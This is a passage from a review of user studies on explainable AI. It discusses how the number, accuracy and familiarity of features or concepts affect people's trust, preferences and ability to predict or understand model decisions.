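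Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested how well people do this with six concepts. They chose six partly because of the Princeton study. In one experiment, participants sorted photographs of two sparrow species, using concepts such as "white throat" and "plain sides". In the other, they sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In each experiment, just under 90 people could change the concepts.

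In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right, compared with 22% and 9% in the email task. They were therefore better at telling wrong concepts from right ones when the concepts were visible properties of a bird, although the tasks also differed in other ways, such as familiarity.

In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected even though they had only six concepts to check. The birds' poses can't explain this, because the researchers chose sparrow photographs in which every relevant concept was clearly visible. Part of the reason is that about a third of participants in each experiment never changed anything. The others must have corrected about half of the wrong concepts in the sparrow photographs. Every experiment used six concepts, so we can't tell from the results whether people would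 have caught more mistakes with three concepts, or fewer mistakes with twelve.

### When the concepts are wrong

A concept bottleneck model can classify pictures correctly while getting many of its concepts wrong. During training, it may learn to give "red bill" a high score for a species whose bill isn't red, because this helps separate that species from others. The score then carries information about the species under a misleading name, which researchers call leakage.

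Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a score that penalises such models. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Sparsity (*S*)** is the share of all available concepts that the model leaves out for a given picture.
- **Precision (*P*)** is the share of the concepts it selects that are really in the picture, according to human labels.
- **Accuracy (*A*)** is the share of pictures it classifies correctly.

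Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*)

The harmonic mean is low whenever one of the three numbers is low. A model with *S* = 0.9, *A* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a Clarity of only 0.25. Panousis and Marcos chose the harmonic mean because they think high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts.

The next table shows three of their models, using the collection of bird photographs from the previous section and its 312 attributes. The first learned to detect concepts from human labels. The other two use CLIP, an image-and-text network that was barely better than chance at detecting these attributes. The last two columns are estimated from the average sparsity and precision.

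| Model | Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity | Concepts selected | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on concept labels | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.775 | 0.72 | 11 | 6 |
| CLIP, longer list | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.832 | 0.33 | 51 | 8 |
| CLIP, shorter list | 0.980 | 0.181 | 0.587 | 0.36 | 6 | 1 |

The second model is the most accurate of the three at naming the species, even though most of its concepts are wrong. The third uses the fewest concepts, but only about one of its six is correct. A designer who looked only at the number of concepts would choose the third model, even though its explanations would mislead people about most of what is in the picture.

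In practice, Clarity changes little with the length of the list. Cutting the second model's list from 51 concepts to 11, with the same precision and accuracy, would raise its Clarity by less than 0.01, because sparsity is measured relative to all 312 available concepts and even a list of 51 counts as quite sparse. A person reading both lists would notice a much bigger difference.

Panousis and Marcos also compare two models on a photograph of chaparral, a type of dry shrubland. Its human labels include 13 of 102 possible concepts. One model selected 20 concepts and got 10 right and 10 wrong, while the other selected 54 and got 11 right and 43 wrong. Picking 54 concepts at random would get about seven right, so the longer list is not much better than chance.

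The shorter list would probably be more useful, but this may be mostly because it is more accurate, not because of how many concepts a person can handle. Half of its concepts are right, compared with a fifth of those in the longer list, so even a person with unlimited time would learn more about the photograph from a concept on the shorter list. When people do better with a short explanation, researchers therefore need to check whether it was also more accurate.

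Shortening a list of concepts often makes it more accurate, because the model drops the concepts it predicts with the least confidence. The researchers tested this by keeping only the strongest concepts for each bird photograph from a model trained on concept labels.

| Concepts kept | Share of concepts correct | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 23% |
| 8 | 75% | 34% |
| 16 | 68% | 48% |
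| 32 | 55% | 61% |
| 64 | 38% | 71% |

With four concepts, most of those the model lists are true of the bird, but it usually misidentifies the species. The four concepts to which it assigns the highest confidence may be properties that many species share, so they would describe the bird well without identifying it. Norrenbrock and colleagues' five-feature classifiers are much more accurate on these birds (about 85%), but their features don't have to match named properties. Requiring concepts that people have names for may therefore make it harder to keep the list short.

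### Do people trust the right models?

To test whether Clarity matches what people think, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people through Prolific, who needed no special knowledge of birds. They took 100 bird photographs and recorded which concepts each of eight models selected for each photograph. Each participant then judged 30 of the 800 pairs of photograph and model. The screen listed up to 70 of the selected concepts and showed how strongly each one counted for or against the model's classification. Using only these concepts, participants judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a five-point scale from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT" (+2).

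The researchers called a model's average rating its trust score and compared it with the model's other scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rises exactly in line with the other score, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Score | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

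People trusted models with correct concepts. Shorter concept lists also tended to get more trust, but this relationship was weaker and could be due to chance. Sparsity had almost no additional effect in an analysis that also included Clarity (p = 0.99). Clarity correlated just as strongly with trust when the researchers calculated it from only precision and accuracy, leaving out sparsity. This suggests that list length had little influence on trust, except that shorter lists were usually more correct.

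The evidence for this is fairly weak, because each correlation is based on only eight models, which fall into two groups. The models trained on concept labels had an average trust score of 0.79, and those that relied on CLIP averaged −0.03. Any measure that separates the two groups would correlate strongly with trust, so the study provides little evidence about which measure is best. The researchers also didn't vary list length and precision independently. A better test would compare lists of 10 and 40 concepts with the same share of correct ones.

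Treating trust as a sign of understanding has a more serious problem. Participants were supposed to judge whether the model had classified the bird correctly. If they could tell this from the concepts, more accurate models should have received higher ratings on average. Instead, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was slightly negative, although this could be due to chance. People seem to have judged whether the concepts sounded right, which is sensible but a poor guide to accuracy when a model can name the right bird for the wrong reasons.

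Participants might still have been able to tell an individual model's correct answers from its mistakes. Panousis and Marcos report only average trust, not how often people's judgments were right. They argue that users can't reliably judge a model with low Clarity, but their published results don't test this. The study therefore provides evidence about which explanations people find convincing, but not about whether concepts help them detect errors.

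### Removing parameters instead of features

Another way to make a network smaller is pruning, which removes some of its parameters, the numbers it learns during training. *Less Is More* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this makes a network easier to explain. This kind of pruning differs from using fewer features because the network keeps the same feature maps and computes them with fewer parameters. Similarly, a simpler way of measuring floor area would not shorten the flat-price formula.

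The researchers trained VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, to recognise ten classes, such as churches, golf balls and chainsaws. They made pruned versions that kept a half, a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the weights in the layers that compute the features. In one experiment, Mechanical Turk workers saw only the 10% of each picture that mattered most to the network and tried to name the object. Workers gave 2,500 answers for each version.

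| Weights kept | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 85.8% |
| One half | 86.4% |
| One quarter | 82.1% |
| One eighth | 81.2% |
| One thirty-second | 81.3% |

Merkle and colleagues see a "sweet spot" with half of the weights, but people gave only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500 than with the full network, which could easily be chance. Accuracy declined more clearly with heavier pruning, though not for every class. With an eighth of the weights, people named dogs more accurately than with the full network (97% instead of 90%) but parachutes less accurately (76% instead of 88%).

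Pruning changed which parts of a picture the network relied on, but people saw equally large parts with every version, so they had no less to take in. For one photograph of a chainsaw, the full network relied partly on a person's pose and a tree, and only one of five people named the object. The version with a quarter of the weights relied on the chainsaw itself, and all five people named it correctly, but none did with the version that had an eighth of the weights.

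In another experiment, participants compared heat maps from two versions of the network and chose the one that seemed more reasonable. The average preferences were tiny, below 0.03 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Overall, participants slightly preferred the version with an eighth of the weights, even though people had named fewer objects correctly with it than with the full network.

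## When people prefer or learn more from longer explanations

In the experiments on formulas and rules, longer explanations took people more time and sometimes made a model's output harder to predict. But in several studies, people found longer explanations more convincing or satisfying, and in one small study, the people with the fullest explanations understood the system best. Most of these results concern people's opinions, so they don't contradict the results on prediction. Short explanations can also lead people to draw false conclusions about what was left out, and prediction tests can miss this.

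### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim use elephants to contrast two kinds of rule. A discriminative rule contains just enough to tell one class from the others, such as "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what the members of a class have in common, so the one for elephants would describe them as heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. Someone who had never seen an elephant could apply the trunk rule without a mistake and still have little idea what an elephant looks like.

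The same contrast appears in rules that a computer learned from data on mushrooms. One short rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, which matches 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A longer rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it matches 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The two rules perform about equally well, but Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer kind more convincing because it doesn't rely on a single criterion.

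They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, which is close to what forward simulation measures. They call it more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They argue that people may find a longer rule more plausible than an otherwise equal shorter one, though they don't dispute that short rules can be easier to apply.

The evidence from two earlier papers is mixed. In 1993, Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models easier to understand for a dataset about labour, but smaller ones easier for a dataset about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the students knew too little about contact lenses to make sense of the extra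 detail.

### Which rule sounds right

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed pairs of rules to online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Workers answered on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. In most pairs, one rule was longer, but both covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate. The researchers picked topics that people would understand but couldn't easily check, so that workers would have to rely on common sense.

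Across five experiments, 390 people gave almost 3,000 judgments. The main test of length used 1,002 of these. In the table, a positive correlation means that people tended to prefer the longer rule, and a negative one the shorter.

| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
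| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | <0.001 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms and showed no clear preference for the other two subjects. The mushroom result is the strongest but also the most fragile, because its 250 judgments concern only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treated the judgments as independent, but a few oddly worded rules could have affected many of them.

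Participants didn't have to apply a rule to a case, so these results are about how plausible the rules seemed and don't conflict with the simulation experiments. This may also explain why participants didn't dislike longer rules here, whereas those in Narayanan and colleagues' alien experiments did.

### Good and bad reasons to prefer a longer rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for explanations in research on cognitive biases. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail made the description sound more like Linda, and extra conditions might make a rule sound more convincing in the same way.

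The comparison with rules is imperfect, though, because adding a condition can make a rule's predictions more reliable, whereas adding a detail can never make a description more probable. Preferring the longer of two rules is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

People may also find longer rules more plausible because they misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. A person who reads a rule this way may think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it actually makes it apply to fewer. The researchers repeated the city and mushroom experiments with test questions that people could pass only if they understood "and" correctly. The correlation between length and plausibility disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

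Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference for longer rules about cities. However, the new questions also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who passed may have been more careful readers in general.

People also tended to prefer the rule containing the condition that other workers rated most relevant to the outcome. The correlation was 0.31 for cities, 0.22 for films and 0.11 for mushrooms, with no effect for traffic accidents. A longer rule is more likely to include a condition that readers find important. For mushrooms, people even preferred rules whose conditions were less relevant on average, so weak conditions apparently didn't put them off a rule that also had a strong one.

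In another experiment, people saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. They preferred rules with a higher success rate (p < 0.001), but the number of films had no detectable effect on their preferences (p = 0.36). In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer one for 53% of 55 films, too few for the one-point difference to mean much. Longer rules often have slightly higher success rates on fewer cases, so showing these figures could make people favour longer rules because of unreliable differences.

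### Explaining a music recommender

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined understanding rather than plausibility, using a working music recommender. The system first found listeners with similar tastes to the participant and used their favourite artists to choose 20 more. It then selected songs by these artists with 100 decision trees, based on features such as tempo, loudness and danceability.

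The researchers varied the explanations' soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, and their completeness, which is how much of the system they cover. They reduced soundness by simplifying the account of each song, and completeness by leaving out other kinds of information.

| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Diagram of the whole system |
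|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Several of the actual trees | 15 | Yes |
| Both medium | One approximate tree | 10 | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | Several of the actual trees | 5 | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One approximate rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes |

All groups also received a list of the features the system could use, and all except the low-completeness group saw how certain it was about each song. The 17 participants had no background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The researchers counted correct statements about the system, subtracted incorrect ones, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

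Most people who received the medium explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected these explanations to work best as a compromise between detail and simplicity. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest and most accurate explanations, and only people in that group correctly described how the system chose songs. Participants in the two high-completeness groups mentioned more of the features the system used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer features it didn't use (4.6 compared with 6.3).

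Detail about individual songs did not help by itself. People who saw the actual trees but little else had some of the lowest scores. Participants in both groups that saw these trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. They also looked at the trees so much that they neglected other parts of the explanation. One woman kept returning to earlier sheets to find out what the songs had in common.

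The most relevant comparison is between two groups that had the same general information but saw different numbers of features for each song. People who saw only one feature had lower scores on average than those who saw the actual trees, and three of them gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One participant, whose sheets kept giving loudness as the reason, complained, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." But the one-feature group was also the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort.

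The distrust was justified, because the recommender used more than one feature. These results are therefore a reason not to describe a complex model with one feature, but they are little evidence about a model that uses only a few. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' QPM, for example, the five features in an explanation are the ones that produce the score.

Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding, so their result comes closest to conflicting with the simulation experiments. But participants only had to describe the system, not calculate what it would recommend. A person can know that the flat-price model uses eight features and still be unable to calculate its prediction. The scoring also somewhat favoured full explanations, because people who saw a diagram of the whole system had more correct things to repeat. The study had only four or five people in each group and no statistical tests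 of the differences, so it is better evidence that short explanations can fail than that longer ones generally work better.

### One, two or three reasons for a credit decision

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, tested much shorter explanations on a larger group. They asked 280 people to rate explanations of a network's predictions about whether a loan was risky. Each explanation contained one, two or three features and took one of three forms, as in these invented examples:

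- **Plain:** Because you want to borrow for four years, the prediction is high risk.
- **Counterfactual:** If you had asked to borrow for two years, the prediction would have changed from high risk to low risk.
- **Complex counterfactual:** Even if you borrowed less, but for longer, the prediction would still be high risk.

Explanations with two or three features did better than those with one.

| Features in the explanation | Rated understandable | Rated sufficiently detailed |
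|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 75% | About 35% |
| 2 | Over 80% | About 50% |
| 3 | Over 80%, but slightly less than with two | About 60% |

The number of features significantly affected both ratings (p < 0.01). Extra features made plain explanations more understandable, made little difference to counterfactuals, and made complex counterfactuals less understandable. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people value a middle level of complexity most. This suggests that designers can include more features in an explanation when its sentence structure is simple.

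The study doesn't show what length would be neither too short nor too long, because it tested at most three features and satisfaction with the amount of detail was still rising at three. The figures are also rough. The researchers reported about 75% for the most understandable combinations of form and length, which is inconsistent with an average above 80% for all two-feature explanations. Participants rated their own experience with machine learning at 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, so many may not count as non-experts.

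These ratings don't conflict with the simulation experiments either, because people said whether an explanation was understandable but nobody tested whether they had understood it. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh note in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* that people prefer complex explanations for complex phenomena but make better choices when they get only the information they need. In their own experiments, leaving out causes that people expected to see lowered trust. Something similar may have happened with the two-feature model of flat prices, which ignored the number of bedrooms.

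### Wanting the classifier to match every detail

Some explanations of image classifiers consist of other photographs that activate the network in a similar way. If all the examples show a person close to a railway track but in varied scenery, the viewer can infer that the network uses the distance to the track and ignores the scenery. A classifier that relies on fewer features therefore produces more varied examples.

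In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people appreciate this variety. Their 59 participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well a simulated AI did its job of labelling photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. Five example images appeared next to each photograph. For each of four features, either all five examples matched the photograph or only two or three did.

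| Feature | Rating when all examples match | Rating when examples vary |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People were right to prefer examples that matched in distance, direction and action, since all three affect the danger. But they should have preferred varied backgrounds, because the background did not affect the danger and a classifier that relies on it may fail in a new place, as the ordinary network did in the TravelingBirds test. The instructions had warned participants that examples could be too similar to the photograph, and that an AI that chose such examples might not recognise other images.

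Most participants (40) had no clear preference between matching and varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones and five preferred varied ones. The small difference in ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.10). When the examples varied in distance, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.01), so they were more lenient towards an AI that had apparently learned the background instead of the danger.

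Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged whether the features in the examples mattered to them, rather than working out what the AI had learned, and ignored the background because it didn't matter to them. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, had found a similar preference for exact matches among 33 participants. If a photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, people gave lower ratings when the examples showed various activities on the tracks, about as low as when all the examples showed the same wrong activity.

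Both experiments measured what people thought of the AI's performance, so they don't show how well people can predict a model's decisions. The results suggest that users may give a designer no credit for removing an irrelevant feature, even if the classifier becomes more reliable. Someone who isn't bothered by a repeated background is also unlikely to report it as a fault. Such faults would be harder to spot in real classifiers, whose example images might share only sunny weather or a rural setting.

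### What people read into a short explanation

A short explanation can be true and still mislead. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease from up to seven features, such as glucose level, blood pressure and body mass index.

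For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information in the explanation, and the other was about something it left out, so the correct answer to the second was always "impossible to infer". For example, a counterfactual gave new glucose and BMI values that would have changed a person's result to low risk. Participants then judged whether glucose and BMI were the two most influential of the seven features, which the counterfactual didn't show.

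The table shows the percentage of people who answered correctly. For missing information, the researchers report the 39% directly, and the other three figures are approximate values calculated from their regression results.

| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Correct about missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two features affect the prediction | 85% | 24% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% | 20% |
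| Counterfactual with two features | 53% | 39% |
| The full model | 50% | 27% |

When the right answer was that they couldn't tell, people mostly did worse than the 33% they would have scored by guessing among the three answers. For the importance chart and the full model, people who drew a false conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that the information was missing.

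The results for stated information are consistent with those of the simulation experiments. Many of these statements were about how a change in a feature would affect the prediction, and people did much better with a chart of two features than with the full model. The chart was also visual, while the full model was a tree or an equation, so the format could also explain the difference.

The results for missing information concern a different outcome and don't show that shorter explanations are worse. People made the fewest false inferences from the two-feature counterfactual and many from the importance chart, which covered every feature. The chart showed how much each feature mattered but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. Some participants may have filled this gap with what they already knew, such as that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes. Measuring the effect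 of length would require comparing shorter and longer versions of the same kind of explanation.

A short counterfactual can mislead. Suppose a model adds 40 points for being over 60 and one point for each unit of BMI, and anyone with 65 points or more is at high risk. A 70-year-old with a BMI of 26 has 66 points. Lowering the BMI to 24 would reduce the total to 64, so a counterfactual would mention only BMI. The reader may conclude that BMI matters most to the result, although age contributes 40 of the 66 points. The counterfactual uses BMI because a small change is enough and nobody can become younger.

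People may make this mistake because they are used to explanations from other people. If a friend says that a fire started because someone dropped a match, you can assume that the match was unusual and that the oxygen in the air was not. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) found in *Inference from explanation* that people make such inferences. Participants used an explanation to infer whether the cause it mentioned was normal when they knew how the causes worked together, and to infer how the causes worked together when they knew what was normal. These inferences are sensible if the speaker mentions what is most worth knowing, but a program may choose features for a different reason.

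People can also infer more from a short selection of causes than it contains. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the rule that determined the outcomes of random draws from urns. Some were shown which draw people would naturally pick as the cause of each outcome. They came closer to the true rule than participants who saw only the outcomes or who received other information about which draws were relevant. How a program selects features may therefore matter as much as how many it shows.

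Readers can draw false inferences even when a model uses only five features per class. A reader shown QPM's five features for the bronzed cowbird might conclude that nothing else in the photograph could change the classification, but the feature QPM uses for the shiny cowbird and not the bronzed can. Showing the two species side by side would reveal this but make the explanation longer.

Xuan and colleagues propose combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance, but they didn't test this. Extra information may not be enough to correct a false belief. Every participant in Kulesza and colleagues' study assumed at some point that the music recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of what it could use.

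## Whether the features shown are ones people understand

The number of features in an explanation doesn't show how easy each one is to understand. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue from their experience building machine learning systems that a model is only as interpretable as its features. They say even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are obscure. If so, people might find six familiar features easier to understand than three obscure ones.

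Nicola Rossberg and colleagues at University College Cork developed a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a feature, and used it to choose a model's features. People who saw two explanations side by side tended to choose the one with the more understandable features. People who rated explanations one at a time gave the two kinds similar scores. Every explanation had five features, so the results don't show whether using fewer would help.

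### Rating a feature before building the model

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) defines understandability as how well people feel they can grasp what a feature means and how it may relate to the outcome. The scale is for tabular data, such as a bank's customer records. For each feature, people rate how much they agree with a set of statements on a five-point scale, with eight statements if the feature is a number and nine if it is a category. The feature's score is the average of these ratings.

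Most of the statements are about whether people understand the feature. For a numeric feature, they cover whether people know what it measures and represents, understand its units, can tell a high value from a low one, and could easily find a definition. For a categorical feature, they include whether people understand all its possible values and how someone assessed them. The last three statements are the same for both kinds of feature. They say that the model should use the feature to predict the outcome, that the feature is important for the outcome, and that its influence is fair.

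The researchers drew their first statements from earlier research and questionnaires, then revised them with the help of six experts, two focus groups with five lay people in total, and a pilot study with 89 people. They then recruited 1,440 adults in six English-speaking countries through Prolific. Each person rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending, such as debt, total cholesterol and "neoplasm stage" (how far a tumour has developed). The researchers used half of the participants' answers to look for statements that people answered in similar ways, and cut the pool of 28 statements to the final two lists. They used the other half's answers to confirm that comprehension and the feature's relation to the outcome are separate dimensions, since a version with only one dimension fitted those answers much worse.

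This is good evidence that people's answers have a consistent structure, but not that people understand the features they rate highly. The scale relies on self-assessment, and the researchers did not test whether participants could interpret a feature's values correctly or would give the same ratings a second time.

The last three statements also make the score partly a measure of approval. One focus-group participant wanted people to be able to flag problematic features, such as postcodes in mortgage decisions. The researchers decided that this concern was separate from understanding, but the final scale still includes the statement about fairness. Suppose someone rates a postcode 5 on the six comprehension statements and 1 on the other three. Its score is (6 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 9, or about 3.7. A feature rated 4 on every statement would score higher, even though the person understands the postcode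 better.

A familiar name doesn't guarantee a high score either. In a small preliminary study reported in *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate features from a telecoms company's records and from a set of health measurements. "Partner" and "hearing (left)" scored worst. The researchers suspect that the scale of measurement was the problem with hearing. People know what hearing is, but a number for it is hard to interpret unless the scale is explained.

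### Choosing five features in two ways

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested whether such scores can improve explanations without making a model less accurate. They used the same two public datasets. One describes 7,043 telecoms customers with 19 features, for predicting who will leave the company. The other describes 55,692 people with 24 features, for predicting who smokes. They collected new ratings through Prolific, about 30 for each feature, and then chose the features in three steps:

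1. They ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.
2. They kept the features above the point where importance levelled off, which left nine for the telecoms data and eight for the health data.
3. From these, they selected the five with the highest understandability scores.

For comparison, they trained a second model on the five most informative features, whatever their understandability.

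| Dataset | In both models | Only in the understandable version | Only in the comparison version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Tech support, contract | Internet service, monthly charges, total charges | Time as a customer, online backup, online security |
| Health | Height, gender, haemoglobin | Age, weight | GTP (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine |

The researchers fixed the number of features at five to keep the explanations short and limit the mental effort of reading them. The versions differ in which features they show. In the health data, for example, the comparison version has three medical terms and the understandable version has one.

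The next table shows balanced accuracy and the features' average understandability on the scale from 1 to 5. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates for the two outcomes, so guessing would give 50%.

| Features used | Telecoms accuracy | Telecoms score | Health accuracy | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.3% | | 83.1% | |
| Five most informative | 75.4% | 3.96 | 75.4% | 3.54 |
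| Five informative and understandable | 75.3% | 4.16 | 75.5% | 3.79 |

Choosing understandable features made almost no difference to accuracy. Using only five features seems to have reduced accuracy much more in the health data, where it was nearly eight points lower than with all 24. Both five-feature models identified about 95% of smokers, but only about 56% of the people they labelled as smokers actually smoked, compared with 71% for the full model. The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the five-feature models but left the full model mostly on its default settings. Tuning it too might have widened the gap.

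In *Improving Explanations*, the researchers chose from the ten most informative features, and accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by at most 1.5 points. Choosing understandable features may reduce accuracy more in other datasets. The method works well when several features predict the outcome about equally well, because the designer can swap one for another. If the only good predictor were a blood test that few people had heard of, leaving it out would reduce accuracy more.

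The gain in understandability was also small, at 0.20 points for the telecoms data and 0.25 for the health data. The lowest average score for any feature in either dataset was 2.94, close to the middle of the scale. Either the features were fairly easy to understand, or people overstated how well they understood them, which the researchers consider possible. The study is therefore a mild test of familiarity, because it did not compare plain features with ones that most participants found baffling.

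### One at a time and side by side

A program turned each prediction into a short text that listed the features supporting it, then any that counted against it. In one example, the reasons to expect a customer to leave were a month-to-month contract, fibre-optic internet, no tech support and above-average monthly charges. Below-average total charges counted against the prediction.

After exclusions, 59 people rated explanations one at a time on ten statements, for a total score between 10 and 50. Another 60 people saw two explanations of the same case, one from each model, and chose the one they understood better.

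| Result for the understandable version | Telecoms | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in average rating | 1.03 points (p = 0.17) | 0.08 points (p = 0.85) |
| Times chosen | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Estimated chance of a person choosing it | 64.5% (p = 0.002) | 71.6% (p < 0.001) |

Rossberg and colleagues give more weight to the choices than to the ratings, because a direct comparison is more sensitive and nobody has validated the rating scale. The ratings were also an imprecise measure for this purpose, because they covered whether the explanation was interesting and whether the model would be accurate, which may have little to do with swapping two or three features.

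But the choices don't show how much better people understood the explanations. Participants had to pick one, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. The preference was strongest in the health data, but the difference in ratings there was almost zero. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.8 points in favour of the comparison version to 1.0 in favour of the understandable one, so a large effect is unlikely. For the telecoms data, an advantage of up to 2.5 points remains possible.

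The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small, that the two versions shared many features, and that they measured how well participants felt they understood instead of testing their comprehension. Participants didn't have to predict the model's output or find a mistake, so the study is evidence about which explanations people like. The selection favoured features that seemed relevant and fair, so people may also have preferred some explanations because the reasons seemed sensible. High monthly charges, for instance, are a more obvious reason to leave a telecoms company than a lack of online backup.

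### The same numbers under different names

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether familiarity helps people predict a system's decisions. Their 177 participants studied 16 decisions by an app, each with a short explanation, and then predicted its decisions in 16 new cases. For one group, the app assessed whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, how much they had drunk, how long they had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full.

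The other group saw the same cases relabeled as decisions about whether chemicals were safe to handle. Units of alcohol became pH, and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC50 or EC10. There were still five features, with the same numerical values and logic.

People predicted 66% of the decisions correctly with the familiar features and 56% with the unfamiliar ones (p < 0.001). Guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 173 other people decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's 63% of the time in the familiar version and 57% in the unfamiliar one.

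The number of features can't explain these differences, and better understanding of the app may not either. People already know that drinking on an empty stomach is riskier, so they could have predicted many decisions without learning anything about the app. When Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions in a third experiment, people made fewer correct predictions with familiar features than with unfamiliar ones. Familiarity therefore seems to help when a model behaves as people expect and to mislead them when it doesn't. The eight-feature formula for flat prices posed a similar problem because extra rooms lowered the price.

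### Three obscure features or six familiar ones

The number of features and their familiarity need separate tests, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a bank has two models that score loan applications, and each approves any application that scores at least 50 points. The table shows how each model scores the same applicant.

| Feature | Value | Points per unit | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
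| Starting points | | | 100 |
| Revolving utilisation | 60 | −0.5 | −30 |
| Delinquency index | 1.5 | −10 | −15 |
| Thin-file score | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| **Score with three obscure features** | | | **47** |
| Starting points | | | 40 |
| Monthly income | $3,000 | +10 per $1,000 | +30 |
| Savings | $2,000 | +2 per $1,000 | +4 |
| Years in current job | 3 | +3 | +9 |
| Monthly debt payments | $500 | −2 per $100 | −10 |
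| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | −8 | −16 |
| Amount requested | $10,000 | −1 per $1,000 | −10 |
| **Score with six familiar features** | | | **47** |

Both models reject the application. Someone who only has to predict the output would probably do better with the model that uses obscure features, because it requires half as many multiplications and they can multiply a delinquency index by 10 without knowing what it is.

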